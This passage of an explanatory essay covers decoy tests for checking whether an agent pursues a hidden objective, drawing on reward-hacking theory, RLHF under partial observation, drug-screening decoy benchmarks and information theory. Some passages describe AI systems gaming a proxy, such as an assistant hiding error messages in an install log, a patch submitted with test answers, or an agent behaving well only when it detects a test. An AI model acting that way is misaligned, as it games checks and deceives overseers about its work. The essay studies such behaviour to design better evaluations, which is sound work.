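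The robot in these examples has only eight options, one for each set of rooms, and the unhackable proxy would become hackable if the robot could also act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the bedroom and kitchen but skips the attic one time in a hundred. Its expected score is 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 in true value. Another policy always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, and scores 2 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy score and the lower true value, so the proxy is now hackable. Lowering the target's proxy score by a hundredth breaks its tie with the decoy in the decoy's favour, just as raising the decoy's score slightly would.

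The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there is more than one action, and that every state is reachable. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all policies in the set in the same order.

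The theorem relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less if later rewards do. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some direction of change raises one and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, a small enough step in that direction stays inside the set, and the policies at either end of the step make the pair of rewards hackable.

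The set of all policies that choose each action with a fixed probability in each state contains an open set. So does the set of policies that come within some fixed margin of the best proxy score. On sets like these, an unhackable proxy that is not constant ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, including ties, so no policy can have an inferior match. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy therefore does not make an inferior match possible. The room example combines an unhackable proxy with an inferior match, which is possible only if the agent's options are limited or the proxy is constant.

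Most decoy tests do limit the options to a short list of finished candidates. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' expected visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the result fails for a set of just two policies, such as a target and its decoy. Since these two tie on the proxy, the proxy is constant on them and cannot be hackable there.

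Skalse and colleagues also caution that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition counts every reversal, including those where the agent would be very unlikely to discover the high-value behaviour. They doubt, for example, that an agent would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a proxy that leaves out something important causes trouble. In its model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than *L* of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

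If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards.

The example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, utility is highest when all four are at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1. In the simulation, utility rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

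Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition for the damage to be unlimited. For every level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set, ignoring the lower bounds on the attributes. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must either break the resource constraint or reduce utility below that level. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy brings utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

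Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimising proxies does harm. Suppose we care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy is *x* alone. This example meets the compactness condition. Maximising the proxy gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is a loss from a start of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The condition is too weak because it does not guarantee harm when the lower bound stops the omitted attribute from falling further.

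The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If the threshold for a good enough state is set below that limit, every feasible state meets it, and the feasible states extend without bound. For example, Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states does not change, and maximising happiness alone is still worse than a balance, but the condition no longer holds.

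Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). It matches the ordinary meaning of "harmful" better than compactness does, but it describes only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

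A decoy can exist under much weaker conditions than any of these. The omitted attribute only has to be able to vary enough to turn a pass into a fail while the reported attributes stay fixed. In the recommendation example, suppose success requires a utility of at least 15. A state with all four attributes at 5 succeeds. A state with revenue and engagement at 5 and the other two at zero has the same visible features but a utility of 10, so it is a decoy. It does not arise from a trade-off, since diversity and well-being could have been higher without lowering the proxy.

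Decoys can exist even when maximising the proxy also maximises utility. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* cannot exceed 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. If neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, the state (0, 5) has both the highest possible proxy value and the highest possible utility, 10. But (3, 2) and (0, 2) tie on the proxy and have utilities of 7 and 4, so if the pass mark for utility is 5, (0, 2) is a decoy for (3, 2). An agent that maximised *y* would do no harm here, but a tester could still use the pair to find out whether the agent cares about *x*.

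Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot can keep every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy is the true utility with those values filled in. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. Decoys also disappear, because the reported attributes determine utility in all the states the robot may now reach.

The amount of harm also depends on the agent's ability, but the existence of a decoy does not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe.

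### Unidentified objectives

When a decoy exists, several candidates have the same visible values, but the objective passes some and fails others. A different problem arises when several objectives fit the same evidence. Suppose a measure reports all three properties of the eight candidates 000 to 111, which rules out decoys. If the only evidence about the objective is that 111 passes and 000 fails, the other six candidates could each pass or fail, so 2⁶ = 64 objectives fit.

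Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this second problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. When evaluators see everything that happens and choose between two episodes with probabilities that depend on the difference in value, unlimited comparisons reveal the value of every episode up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

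The researchers then suppose that evaluators see only part of each episode, such as a log. An evaluator who sees observation *o* considers which episodes might have produced it and judges by their average value:

estimated value of *o* = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*)

Here *G*(*s*) is the true value of episode *s*, and *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability the evaluator gives to *s* after seeing *o*. The feedback depends on *G* only through its average under these probabilities for each observation. A change to *G* that averages to zero for every observation therefore doesn't affect the feedback. But some changes are impossible because an episode's value must be a sum of rewards for the states it passes through, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines *G*, up to a constant, if and only if every possible nonzero change has a nonzero average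 for at least one observation. This assumes that whoever interprets the feedback knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, and may use a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or didn't use the command. The feedback then shows only the average value of the two cases. Values of 6 without the command and 4 with it would produce the same feedback as values of 0 and 10, so the feedback doesn't show whether the user objects to hiding errors.

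In another example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a Python package. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, so an empty log can mean that the installation worked or that the assistant skipped it. Here the feedback does determine the objective, because the only kind of change that would leave the evaluator's averages the same is one that no sum of rewards over states can produce.

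Yet the NumPy example has a decoy. If the log is the public measure, a successful installation with an empty log is a target, and a skipped installation with an empty log matches it but fails. Comparisons can show exactly how much the user values a working installation without showing which of two empty logs came from one, so identifying the objective does not guarantee being able to check a particular candidate.

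Lang and colleagues tested two settings of each example with simulated evaluators. Standard training, which assumes the evaluator sees everything, missed the best policy in all four settings. Training that used the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The feedback left the objective ambiguous in both CUDA settings. The second method failed in one of them, and the researchers attributed its success in the other to luck.

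The same difficulty arises when inferring an agent's goal from its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model. An agent that submits the leap-year patch with the list of answers may want only a high score, or it may want a correct function and believe it has written one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to tests of whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. Its main theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many interactions, that the agent's behaviour may depend on cues that suggest it is being tested, and that two hypotheses about the agent's goals imply identical behaviour in the observed interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on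 those interactions alone can determine which hypothesis is true.

Santos-Grueiro does not intend this as a universal impossibility result. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because observations cannot separate two hypotheses that predict the same observations. The theorem assumes such a pair exists and does not prove it, so its relevance to a given agent and test depends on whether such a pair is realistic there.

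In effect, the theorem describes a matched pair of agents that behave the same under test but have different goals. A decoy test is also a finite set of observed interactions, so it has the same limit. An agent that takes the target in all eight pairs may always pursue the hidden objective, or may pursue it only when the choice looks like a test.

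## Which features are matched, and how closely, in drug screening

Virtual screening uses software to pick out the molecules in a large collection that are most likely to bind to a particular protein. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, and a laboratory can test only a small share of the molecules it could buy, so chemists start with those the software ranks highest. Some programs look for molecules that resemble known binders. Others use *docking*, which fits a three-dimensional model of each molecule into a pocket of the protein and scores the fit. To test a program, researchers mix known binders with decoys and check whether the program ranks the binders near the top.

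Each molecule is a candidate, and the hidden objective is to bind to the protein. The visible features are a few simple properties such as weight, and the public proxy is any score that uses only those properties. The screening program is the agent, and matched decoys test whether its ranking depends on anything besides the simple properties. (Drug researchers call the protein the "target", but here the targets are the molecules that bind.)

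### From random molecules to matched ones

The first decoys were chosen at random. *Decoys Selection in Benchmarking Datasets* (Réau, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice to a test of docking programs in 2000, which mixed 10 known binders with 990 random molecules for each of two proteins. But random molecules often differ from binders in obvious ways. Docking programs tend to give larger molecules better scores, so they can rank large binders highly just because they are large (Mysinger, Carchia and colleagues, *Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced (DUD-E)*). By 2003 one group was choosing decoys with about the same weight and polarity as the binders.

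*Benchmarking sets for molecular docking* (2006) introduced the Directory of Useful Decoys, or DUD, with 2,950 binders for 40 proteins. Each binder has 36 decoys that resemble it physically, so that a program can't succeed on gross features alone, but have a different chemical structure, so that they are unlikely to bind. Some decoys serve more than one protein, so there are 95,316 in all. (Réau and colleagues give 95,326, but *Community benchmarks for virtual screening* gives the lower number, which also fits the 2006 total of 98,266 compounds.) For most of the proteins, docking was at least half a log unit (about three times) better at concentrating binders at the top of the ranking when the decoys came from an unmatched database.

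Matching can also make a test easier. Mysinger and colleagues found that, for three of 102 proteins, docking did much better against matched decoys than against a random drug-like background. Two of these proteins have small binders, which scored poorly against the generally larger random molecules. Matching removes the effect of size, whether that effect helps or hurts the docking program.

### How DUD-E chooses its decoys

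DUD-E, the enhanced directory that Mysinger and colleagues released in 2012, covers 102 proteins, with 22,886 binders and about 1.4 million decoys. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect molecules that bind to the protein at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less, according to ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements. (A lower concentration means stronger binding.) Group those that share a skeleton of rings and linkers, and keep only the strongest binder or binders in each group, so that no chemical family dominates.
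2. Compute six properties of each binder: its weight, its preference for oil over water (logP), its net electric charge, and its numbers of rotatable bonds, hydrogen-bond donors and hydrogen-bond acceptors. A binder that can carry different charges at near-neutral acidity gets a separate set of decoys for each.
3. Search ZINC, a database of purchasable molecules, for molecules whose six properties fall within a window around the binder's. The window has seven possible widths, and the search narrows or widens it to find between 3,000 and 9,000 molecules.
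4. Compare the structure of each molecule with that of every known binder, and keep the 25% that are least similar to any of them.
5. Assign each remaining molecule to a single binder, and pick 50 at random for each binder.

The fourth step uses *fingerprints*, which record the small groups of atoms in a molecule. The *Tanimoto coefficient* measures how similar two fingerprints are. It is the number of groups that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one contains. If two molecules have 40 groups each and share 20, the coefficient is 20/60, or about 0.33.

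Because the window adapts, a binder that physically resembles many molecules in ZINC gets closer matches than an unusual one.

DUD-E also records which decoys belong to which binder, information that the released version of DUD had lost. A tester needs this record to offer matched pairs. Calculating the usual scores doesn't require it, because they compare every binder with every decoy for the same protein, including decoys chosen to match a different binder. In many of those comparisons the two molecules differ widely in weight, although the binders and decoys are alike as groups.

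### Clues outside the feature list

Decoys match binders only on the features their designers listed. DUD's designers left out net charge, and Mysinger and colleagues report that 42% of its binders were charged but only 15% of its decoys were. A program that ranked charged molecules first, without using the protein, would therefore have found binders among them about 2.7 times as often as in the whole set.

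DUD-E added charge to the list of matched features, but the imbalance came back. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks*, explain that DUD-E supplies each molecule as a flat structure in one charged form. Their software generated all the forms likely at the body's acidity, which upset the balance. Their revised set, DUDE-Z, uses prebuilt three-dimensional models with fixed charges, and matches charge exactly. So a match can depend on the software that computes the features as well as on which features are listed.

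Chemical structure offers many more clues. In *Learning Deep Architectures for Interaction Prediction in Structure-based Virtual Screening* (2016), Gonczarek, Tomczak and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the fingerprints of binders and decoys for 72 of DUD-E's proteins and tested it on the other 30. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen binder ranks above a randomly chosen decoy. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their model reached 0.904 without any information about the proteins, while the docking program Smina reached 0.700.

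In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) traced the source of such success. For each of the 102 proteins, they trained a neural network on three-dimensional models of molecules docked in the protein, then tested it on unseen binders and decoys. The average AUC was 0.98. They trained a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein, and the average was still 0.98. Networks trained with the protein also did equally well when tested without it. For many proteins, training on five binders and five decoys was enough to produce a high score.

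A network that never receives the protein cannot base its predictions on how well a molecule fits it. Chen and colleagues distinguish two other sources of success. *Analogue bias* arises because molecules that bind to the same protein often resemble one another. *Decoy bias* arises because the rules for choosing decoys give them recognisable traits. Analogue bias can be somewhat useful in real screening, since it helps to find more molecules of a known kind, but decoy bias is useless there because the molecules in a real library were not chosen by those rules.

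To separate the two, the researchers replaced DUD-E's decoys with binders of other proteins. The average AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 for networks tested on the protein they had been trained for, so the likeness among binders could account for most of that success. For networks tested on proteins with a different function, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.50, which is chance. The individual results behind the 0.62 varied widely. Eleven networks trained on unrelated proteins scored above 0.9 on the enzyme COMT, including one trained on HIV integrase that scored 0.998. The binders in the training sets did not resemble COMT's, so Chen and colleagues attribute these scores to decoy bias.

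A high score on DUD-E therefore shows at most that a program uses something besides the six properties. Testing whether that involves the protein requires a further control, such as removing the protein. The same question applies to later results on DUDE-Z. Vu, Fooladi and Kirchmair (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning-Based Pose Sampling with Established Scoring Functions for Virtual Screening*, kept the docked positions from one program, Vina, and replaced its scoring formula with a neural network called Gnina. The average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84. Exact matching on charge rules out charge as the reason, but the increase alone does not show that Gnina judges fit better.

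### Decoys that may bind after all

A decoy has to fail the hidden objective, but most of these molecules are only presumed to fail. According to DUD-E's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its makers made some effort to exclude binders but did not test the decoys. Most molecules do not bind to most proteins, so the presumption is reasonable for a molecule picked at random, but it is less safe for one picked to resemble a binder.

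Irwin Lab's *DUD Release 2* (2006) mentions two doubtful decoys in the original directory. They were identical or similar to molecules that crystal structures had already shown bound to the target proteins. The lab had left those molecules off its list of binders, so the similarity filter could not catch the decoys.

Other doubtful decoys had *warheads*, groups of atoms that are critical for binding to a particular protein. Mysinger and colleagues looked for them in decoys for three proteins. A similarity filter from their earlier work let through 39%, 53% and 96% of the molecules that might carry the warhead. Keeping only the least similar quarter cut these shares to 0.2%, 0% and 5.8%.

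A false decoy, one that does bind, counts against a program that correctly ranks it as a binder. Suppose a set has 50 decoys for each known binder, and 1% of the decoys bind. There is then one false decoy for every two known binders. A perfect program would rank all three at the top, and a third of its top choices would be counted as mistakes. In a test that pairs one target with one decoy, a false decoy means that both options are targets, so we cannot tell from the agent's choice whether it follows the objective.

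The obvious remedy is to use molecules that a laboratory has tested. DUD-E includes 9,219 of these, which showed no measurable binding at 30 micromolar or more. It has far more untested ones, 1.4 million, because researchers seldom report molecules that don't bind.

The easier remedy is to require decoys to differ more in structure from known binders, and this creates the clue that Chen and colleagues found. Mysinger and colleagues, who made DUD-E, called DUD's limit on similarity "in retrospect, far too generous". But if every decoy comes from the quarter of candidates least similar to the known binders, then a molecule that looks like a known binder is probably a binder, and a program that only measures similarity will do very well. Mysinger and colleagues therefore warn against using DUD-E to test such programs.

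The two errors push scores in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. When Mysinger and colleagues replaced DUD's decoys but kept the same binders, the average score for 37 proteins rose from 14.8% to 19.7%, on a scale where random ranking scores 0 and the top of the list counts most. The new decoys matched the binders' properties more closely, which should have lowered the score. They attribute the rise to removing false decoys, since they saw far fewer high-scoring decoys that looked like binders. But they concede that the greater structural difference between decoys and binders could also have raised scores artificially.

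Closer matching on the listed properties does not remove this structural clue. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a system that designs new molecules to match a binder's properties more closely than any in a catalogue. On one measure of structural similarity to the binders, its decoys for DUD-E averaged 0.26, against 0.25 for the original decoys. This suggests that closer matching adds little risk of false decoys, but it also leaves about the same difference in structure for a program to use.

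### How close a match has to be

The exact condition for a decoy requires equal features, but two molecules rarely have identical weights. If they match only approximately, the small visible difference might be why one binds and the other does not. To rule this out, a tester needs to know how much a difference of that size could affect binding.

Let *G* be a graded version of the objective, such as strength of binding. Suppose that changing a visible feature by one unit, with everything else held fixed, changes *G* by at most *L*. If a target *t* and a decoy *d* differ by *e* in that feature and in nothing else that matters, then

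|*G(t)* − *G(d)*| ≤ *L* × *e*

If the target and decoy differ in *G* by more than *L* × *e*, unmatched features must account for at least the excess. A hybrid with the decoy's value on the visible feature and the target's value on everything else would differ from the target in *G* by at most *L* × *e*. It would differ from the decoy only in unmatched features, so any remaining change in *G* must come from them. With several visible features, the tester adds up *L* × *e* for each of them.

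The bound needs a graded objective because a pass-or-fail objective changes abruptly at its threshold. If the threshold is 1 micromolar, a molecule that binds at 0.99 passes and one that binds at 1.01 fails, and a trivial difference in molecular weight could account for that. DUD-E avoids such cases among its tested molecules by requiring binders to bind at 1 micromolar or below and decoys to show no binding at 30 micromolar. Molecules in between belong to neither group.

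*Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening* (Gani, 2026) describes a docking screen with ordinary tolerances. A language model, working as a coding agent, set up and ran the screen for a receptor called FPR2, using 1,000 binders and 9,829 decoys that it had collected. Each decoy had to be within 25 daltons of its binder in weight (a dalton is about the weight of a hydrogen atom), within 1.0 in logP, within 1 in hydrogen-bond donors, and within 2 in both acceptors and rotatable bonds. The decoy's Tanimoto coefficient with the nearest binder had to be below 0.35.

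Suppose we measure binding in tenfold steps, so that a molecule that binds at 1 micromolar is one step stronger than one that binds at 10 micromolar. The values of *L* in the table are invented, because nobody has established real ones for this receptor.

| Feature | Tolerance *e* | Invented *L*, in steps per unit | *L* × *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 25 daltons | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| LogP | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
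| Donors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Acceptors | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Rotatable bonds | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.15 |

With these values, the visible gaps could account for up to 1.15 steps, a factor of about 14. The study accepted binders as weak as 10 micromolar. If a 10 micromolar binder had a decoy that bound at 100 micromolar, one step weaker, the visible gaps could explain the whole difference. If the binder bound at 0.01 micromolar instead, it would differ from the same decoy by four steps, and unmatched features would have to account for at least 2.85 of them.

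The real values of *L* may be much larger. Li, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *CAUSALBIND*, describe binding as depending on a small contact area and a few decisive interactions, such as hydrogen bonds. If so, one extra donor in the right place could change binding strength by far more than 0.2 steps. Chen and colleagues mention two chemically similar molecules that bind to the blood-clotting protein factor Xa at 1 nanomolar and 7 picomolar, a difference of more than two steps. It is therefore safer to match donors, acceptors and charge exactly, which makes their terms zero whatever *L* is, and to allow a tolerance only for features like weight, where one unit is unlikely to matter much.

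The bound concerns the objective, but an approximate match also affects the agent. A program that ranks molecules only by weight will score two of equal weight the same, but it will pick the heavier of two that differ by 10 daltons. If the binders are usually heavier, the program will seem to recognise binding. A tolerance limits the weight difference in each pair, but the binder could still be heavier in every pair, so a tester should also make the decoy heavier in about half of them. Gani checked for a general imbalance by comparing the distributions of all five properties in the two groups. DUD-E would fail such a check because all its molecules above 500 daltons are binders, according to an analysis that Chen and colleagues cite.

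In Gani's study, the docking program Uni-Dock had an AUC of about 0.70 with default settings and 0.73 when the agent followed a file of expert advice. These scores may reflect a real ability to judge fit, but Gani did not match charge or check for other regularities, such as the number of aromatic rings, and any of these could have contributed. The decoys are also not confirmed non-binders. The agent excluded every molecule with an FPR2 measurement in ChEMBL, which removed known binders but also every molecule that a laboratory had found not to bind.

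### Harder decoys

If researchers choose decoys from molecules already recorded as inactive, they can allow the decoys to resemble binders in structure too. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues did this for 93 proteins in *TopU-LBVS* (2026). For each protein, they searched the molecules that ChEMBL's data mark as inactive for decoys that would make six physical properties and a set of structural features reveal as little as possible about which molecules bind. They then trained a classifier on those features and rejected any set of decoys that it could easily separate from the binders. This test is much stricter than the condition for a decoy to exist, which requires only that the features leave some doubt about success.

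They measured the effect of these decoys on seven of the proteins. Ten models, from simple fingerprint comparison to large neural networks, ranked the same binders twice, once among the hard decoys and once among random ones from the same cleaned database. Both rankings used the same training data and 40 decoys per binder.

The measure was the *enrichment factor* at 1%, which is the proportion of molecules in the top 1% of the ranking that are binders, divided by the proportion in the whole set. With 100 binders and 4,000 decoys, the top 1% is 41 molecules, and the factor equals the number of binders among them. That number would average 1 for a random ranking and be 41 for a perfect one.

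The average over all models and proteins was 21.2 with random decoys and 5.5 with hard ones. In the example, that means about 21 binders in the top 41 places, compared with five or six. Random decoys gave the higher result in 67 of the 70 combinations of model and protein. With hard decoys, the result fell from 25.6 to 4.0 for the protein EGFR, but only from 13.1 to 12.8 for the liver enzyme CYP3A4. A tester therefore cannot assume that one matching procedure makes the task equally hard for every protein.

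Since only the decoys changed, most of the models' apparent skill depended on differences from binders that the hard decoys lack. Part of the drop could still come from false decoys, which are more likely among molecules that resemble binders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some inactive labels may be wrong. An average of 5.5 is well above chance, so the models retained some useful information.

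That information came mostly from training on other molecules. In a separate test on all 93 proteins, Zhou and colleagues trained the models on part of each hard set and tested them on the rest. The best model's enrichment factor, now measured in the top 10%, was 1.12, barely better than a random ranking. These models learned almost nothing about the hard sets from dozens of binders, although five binders and five decoys had been enough to learn the clues in many of DUD-E's sets.

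Matched decoys are a poor guide to performance in a real search, where most of the library looks nothing like a binder. Stein and colleagues warn that developers who tune a program only against matched decoys can give too much weight to electric charge, because the tuning set contains no molecules with extreme charges. They add two unmatched sets, one of molecules with a wide range of charges and one of average molecules from the library. These sets test whether the program can reject molecules that differ from binders in obvious ways, which matched decoys do not test.

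A benchmark can leak answers even when its inactive molecules have been tested in the laboratory. LIT-PCBA, released in 2020, uses laboratory-tested molecules for 15 proteins and was meant to correct the faults of DUD-E. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and the test data, counting molecules that differ only in three-dimensional arrangement as the same. For one protein, they also found 323 pairs of closely similar binders with one in the training data and the other in the test data. They then ranked each test molecule by its similarity to the nearest binder in the training data, a method that requires no model training. Its median enrichment factor was 4.15, the same as that of two leading neural networks.

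Huang and colleagues conclude that either leakage dominates the scores or the networks have no measurable advantage over a simple similarity method. The duplicated inactive molecules cannot explain that method's result, because it uses only binders. They could still help a trained model, which can memorise them as inactive without learning why they don't bind.

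## Must the agent be able to tell the decoy from the target?

If the agent's only option is to take one of the two candidates, it needs some information about which is the target for its choice to reveal its aims. Without any, it takes the target half the time whatever it wants. The information need not be conclusive. An agent that can't tell the candidates apart may still reveal its aims if it has other options, such as giving something up to find out which is the target.

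Suppose the tester in the leap-year example hides the code. The agent sees two files, A and B, each with four passes, and must submit one without opening or running either. A coin toss decided which file contains the calendar rule. An agent that cares only about giving the user a correct function will submit the right file half the time, and so will an agent that cares only about its score.

The argument has three premises:

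1. The tester infers the agent's aims from how often it takes the target.
2. The agent's choice depends only on its aims, its information and chance.
3. The agent's information is the same whichever candidate is the target.

It follows that the test cannot reveal the agent's aims. Suppose an agent picks file A with probability *q*. Since its information does not depend on where the target is, neither does *q*. The target is in A half the time and in B half the time, so

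*P*(agent takes the target) = ½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½

The agent's aims may affect *q*, for instance if it has a taste for the letter A, but *q* cancels out.

The target and decoy must have the same visible features, or they do not match. The agent must also have information that distinguishes them, or we learn nothing from which one it chooses. The leap-year pair meets both conditions when the agent can read the code.

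### How much information is enough

An agent usually knows something about which candidate is better without being sure. *Total variation distance* measures how much its information can help. Let *P*_A be the probability distribution of the agent's information when the target is A, and *P*_B the distribution when the target is B. The distance between them, *δ*, is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one event, as *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) explains. When the agent's information can take only countably many values *x*,

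*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*_A(*x*) − *P*_B(*x*)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. With the target and decoy in random order,

best possible accuracy = ½ (1 + *δ*)

To see why, take any rule that picks A when the agent's information falls in some set *E* and picks B otherwise. The rule is right with probability *P*_A(*E*) when the target is A, and 1 − *P*_B(*E*) when it is B. Its average accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ (*P*_A(*E*) − *P*_B(*E*)), and the difference in brackets cannot exceed *δ*. The difference equals *δ* if the agent always picks the candidate that makes its information more probable. Picking at random between several such rules averages their accuracies, so it can't beat the best one. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the same result in terms of errors. The two error rates of the best test add up to 1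 − *δ*, so with equal odds the expected error is half of that.

Suppose the agent can't open the files, but a colleague names the one that is probably correct and is right 70% of the time. The colleague names A with probability 0.7 if the target is A and 0.3 if it is B, so

*δ* = ½ (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) = 0.4

and the best possible accuracy is ½ × 1.4 = 0.7. The agent can do no better than take the colleague's advice. If the colleague has an opinion on only half the pairs, *δ* falls to 0.2 and the best accuracy to 60%. Weak clues also add up. If three colleagues judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

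So partial evidence is enough for a test, but the tester needs more pairs to detect its effect. The table shows roughly how many pairs the tester needs to set a pass mark that a guesser reaches at most 5% of the time and an agent with the stated accuracy reaches at least 80% of the time.

| Agent's accuracy | Pairs | Correct choices required | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that the agent passes |
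|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 91 | 4.8% | 81% |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 81% |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 81% |

Halving the agent's margin over 50%, from 20 points to 10, quadruples the number of pairs needed. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the general rule that, for large samples, the best test's error shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the *Chernoff information*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. By that measure, an agent with 90% accuracy is about 22 times as easy to distinguish from a guesser as one with 60%, close to the ratio of 20 in the table. Since each pair has to be different, a tester with a weakly informed agent might have to write 160 functions and a decoy for each. It usually takes less work to find pairs that the agent can tell apart more easily.

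The tester should also compare the agent's accuracy with the best it could have achieved. An agent that has only the colleague's advice and takes the target 70% of the time is doing as well as possible. If an agent can read the code and could be right every time, 70% is a poor result. An agent would average 70% by deliberately taking the target in 40% of the pairs and guessing in the rest, since 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7.

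The same reasoning gives a minimum accuracy of ½ (1 − *δ*), which an agent reaches by always choosing the candidate that is more likely to be the decoy, given its information. An agent that consistently takes the decoy, and so has an accuracy well below one half, must have some information about which candidate is which.

The bound covers any source of information, so the agent doesn't have to find the difference by reasoning. It may remember that one of the patches failed in another project, or test each patch by running it on 2028. Similarly, Fisher's tea drinker had to identify by taste the cups that had the milk first, without having to explain why they tasted different. Memory can also provide an unintended clue, for instance if every target comes from published code and every decoy is new.

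The formula gives the accuracy of an agent that uses its information perfectly, but an agent with limited time or skill may be far less accurate.

### Other choices the agent can make

An agent that can't tell the target from the decoy may still know that one of them probably fails. If it can act on that knowledge, its behaviour may reveal its aims before it knows which one to take.

Suppose a working function is worth $100 to the user, a broken one is worth nothing, and the agent can buy a perfect test of either file. The expected value of the agent's choice is $50 without the test and $100 with it. An agent that cares only about the objective should pay up to $50 for the test. An agent that cares only about the number of passes should pay nothing, because both files have four passes.

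A less reliable test is worth less. If the distributions of its result for the target and for the decoy are a total variation distance *δ* apart, the test raises the agent's best accuracy from ½ to ½(1 + *δ*), so it's worth *δ*/2. The colleague's advice, which is right 70% of the time, is worth 0.2. An agent that already has this advice would gain only 0.3 from a perfect test, because its accuracy is already 0.7.

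The earlier argument does not rule this out, because it assumed that the tester looks only at which candidate the agent takes. An agent that can pay for a test still has to know that the files may differ in a way that matters, and that the test could reveal the difference.

An agent that buys the test may not care about the objective, since some agents run tests out of habit. To check for this, the tester can tell the agent that two files are both correct and then offer the same test on them. The result can't help the user, so an agent that still buys the test has some other reason. A refusal is also hard to interpret, especially if the price is near ½ or the agent doubts that the test works. Varying the price helps, because an agent that buys at 0.05 but refuses at 0.3 appears to give the objective some weight, though less than it gives to the price.

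The agent may also be able to hedge. If it can submit both files and the user needs only one that works, submitting both guarantees success. An agent that follows only the proxy gains nothing by submitting the second file. If the agent is instead buying 100 parts from two suppliers, one of which makes faulty parts, splitting the order evenly gets it 50 good parts. Giving the whole order to one supplier at random also gets it 50 on average, so an agent that wants as many good parts as possible on average has no reason to split.

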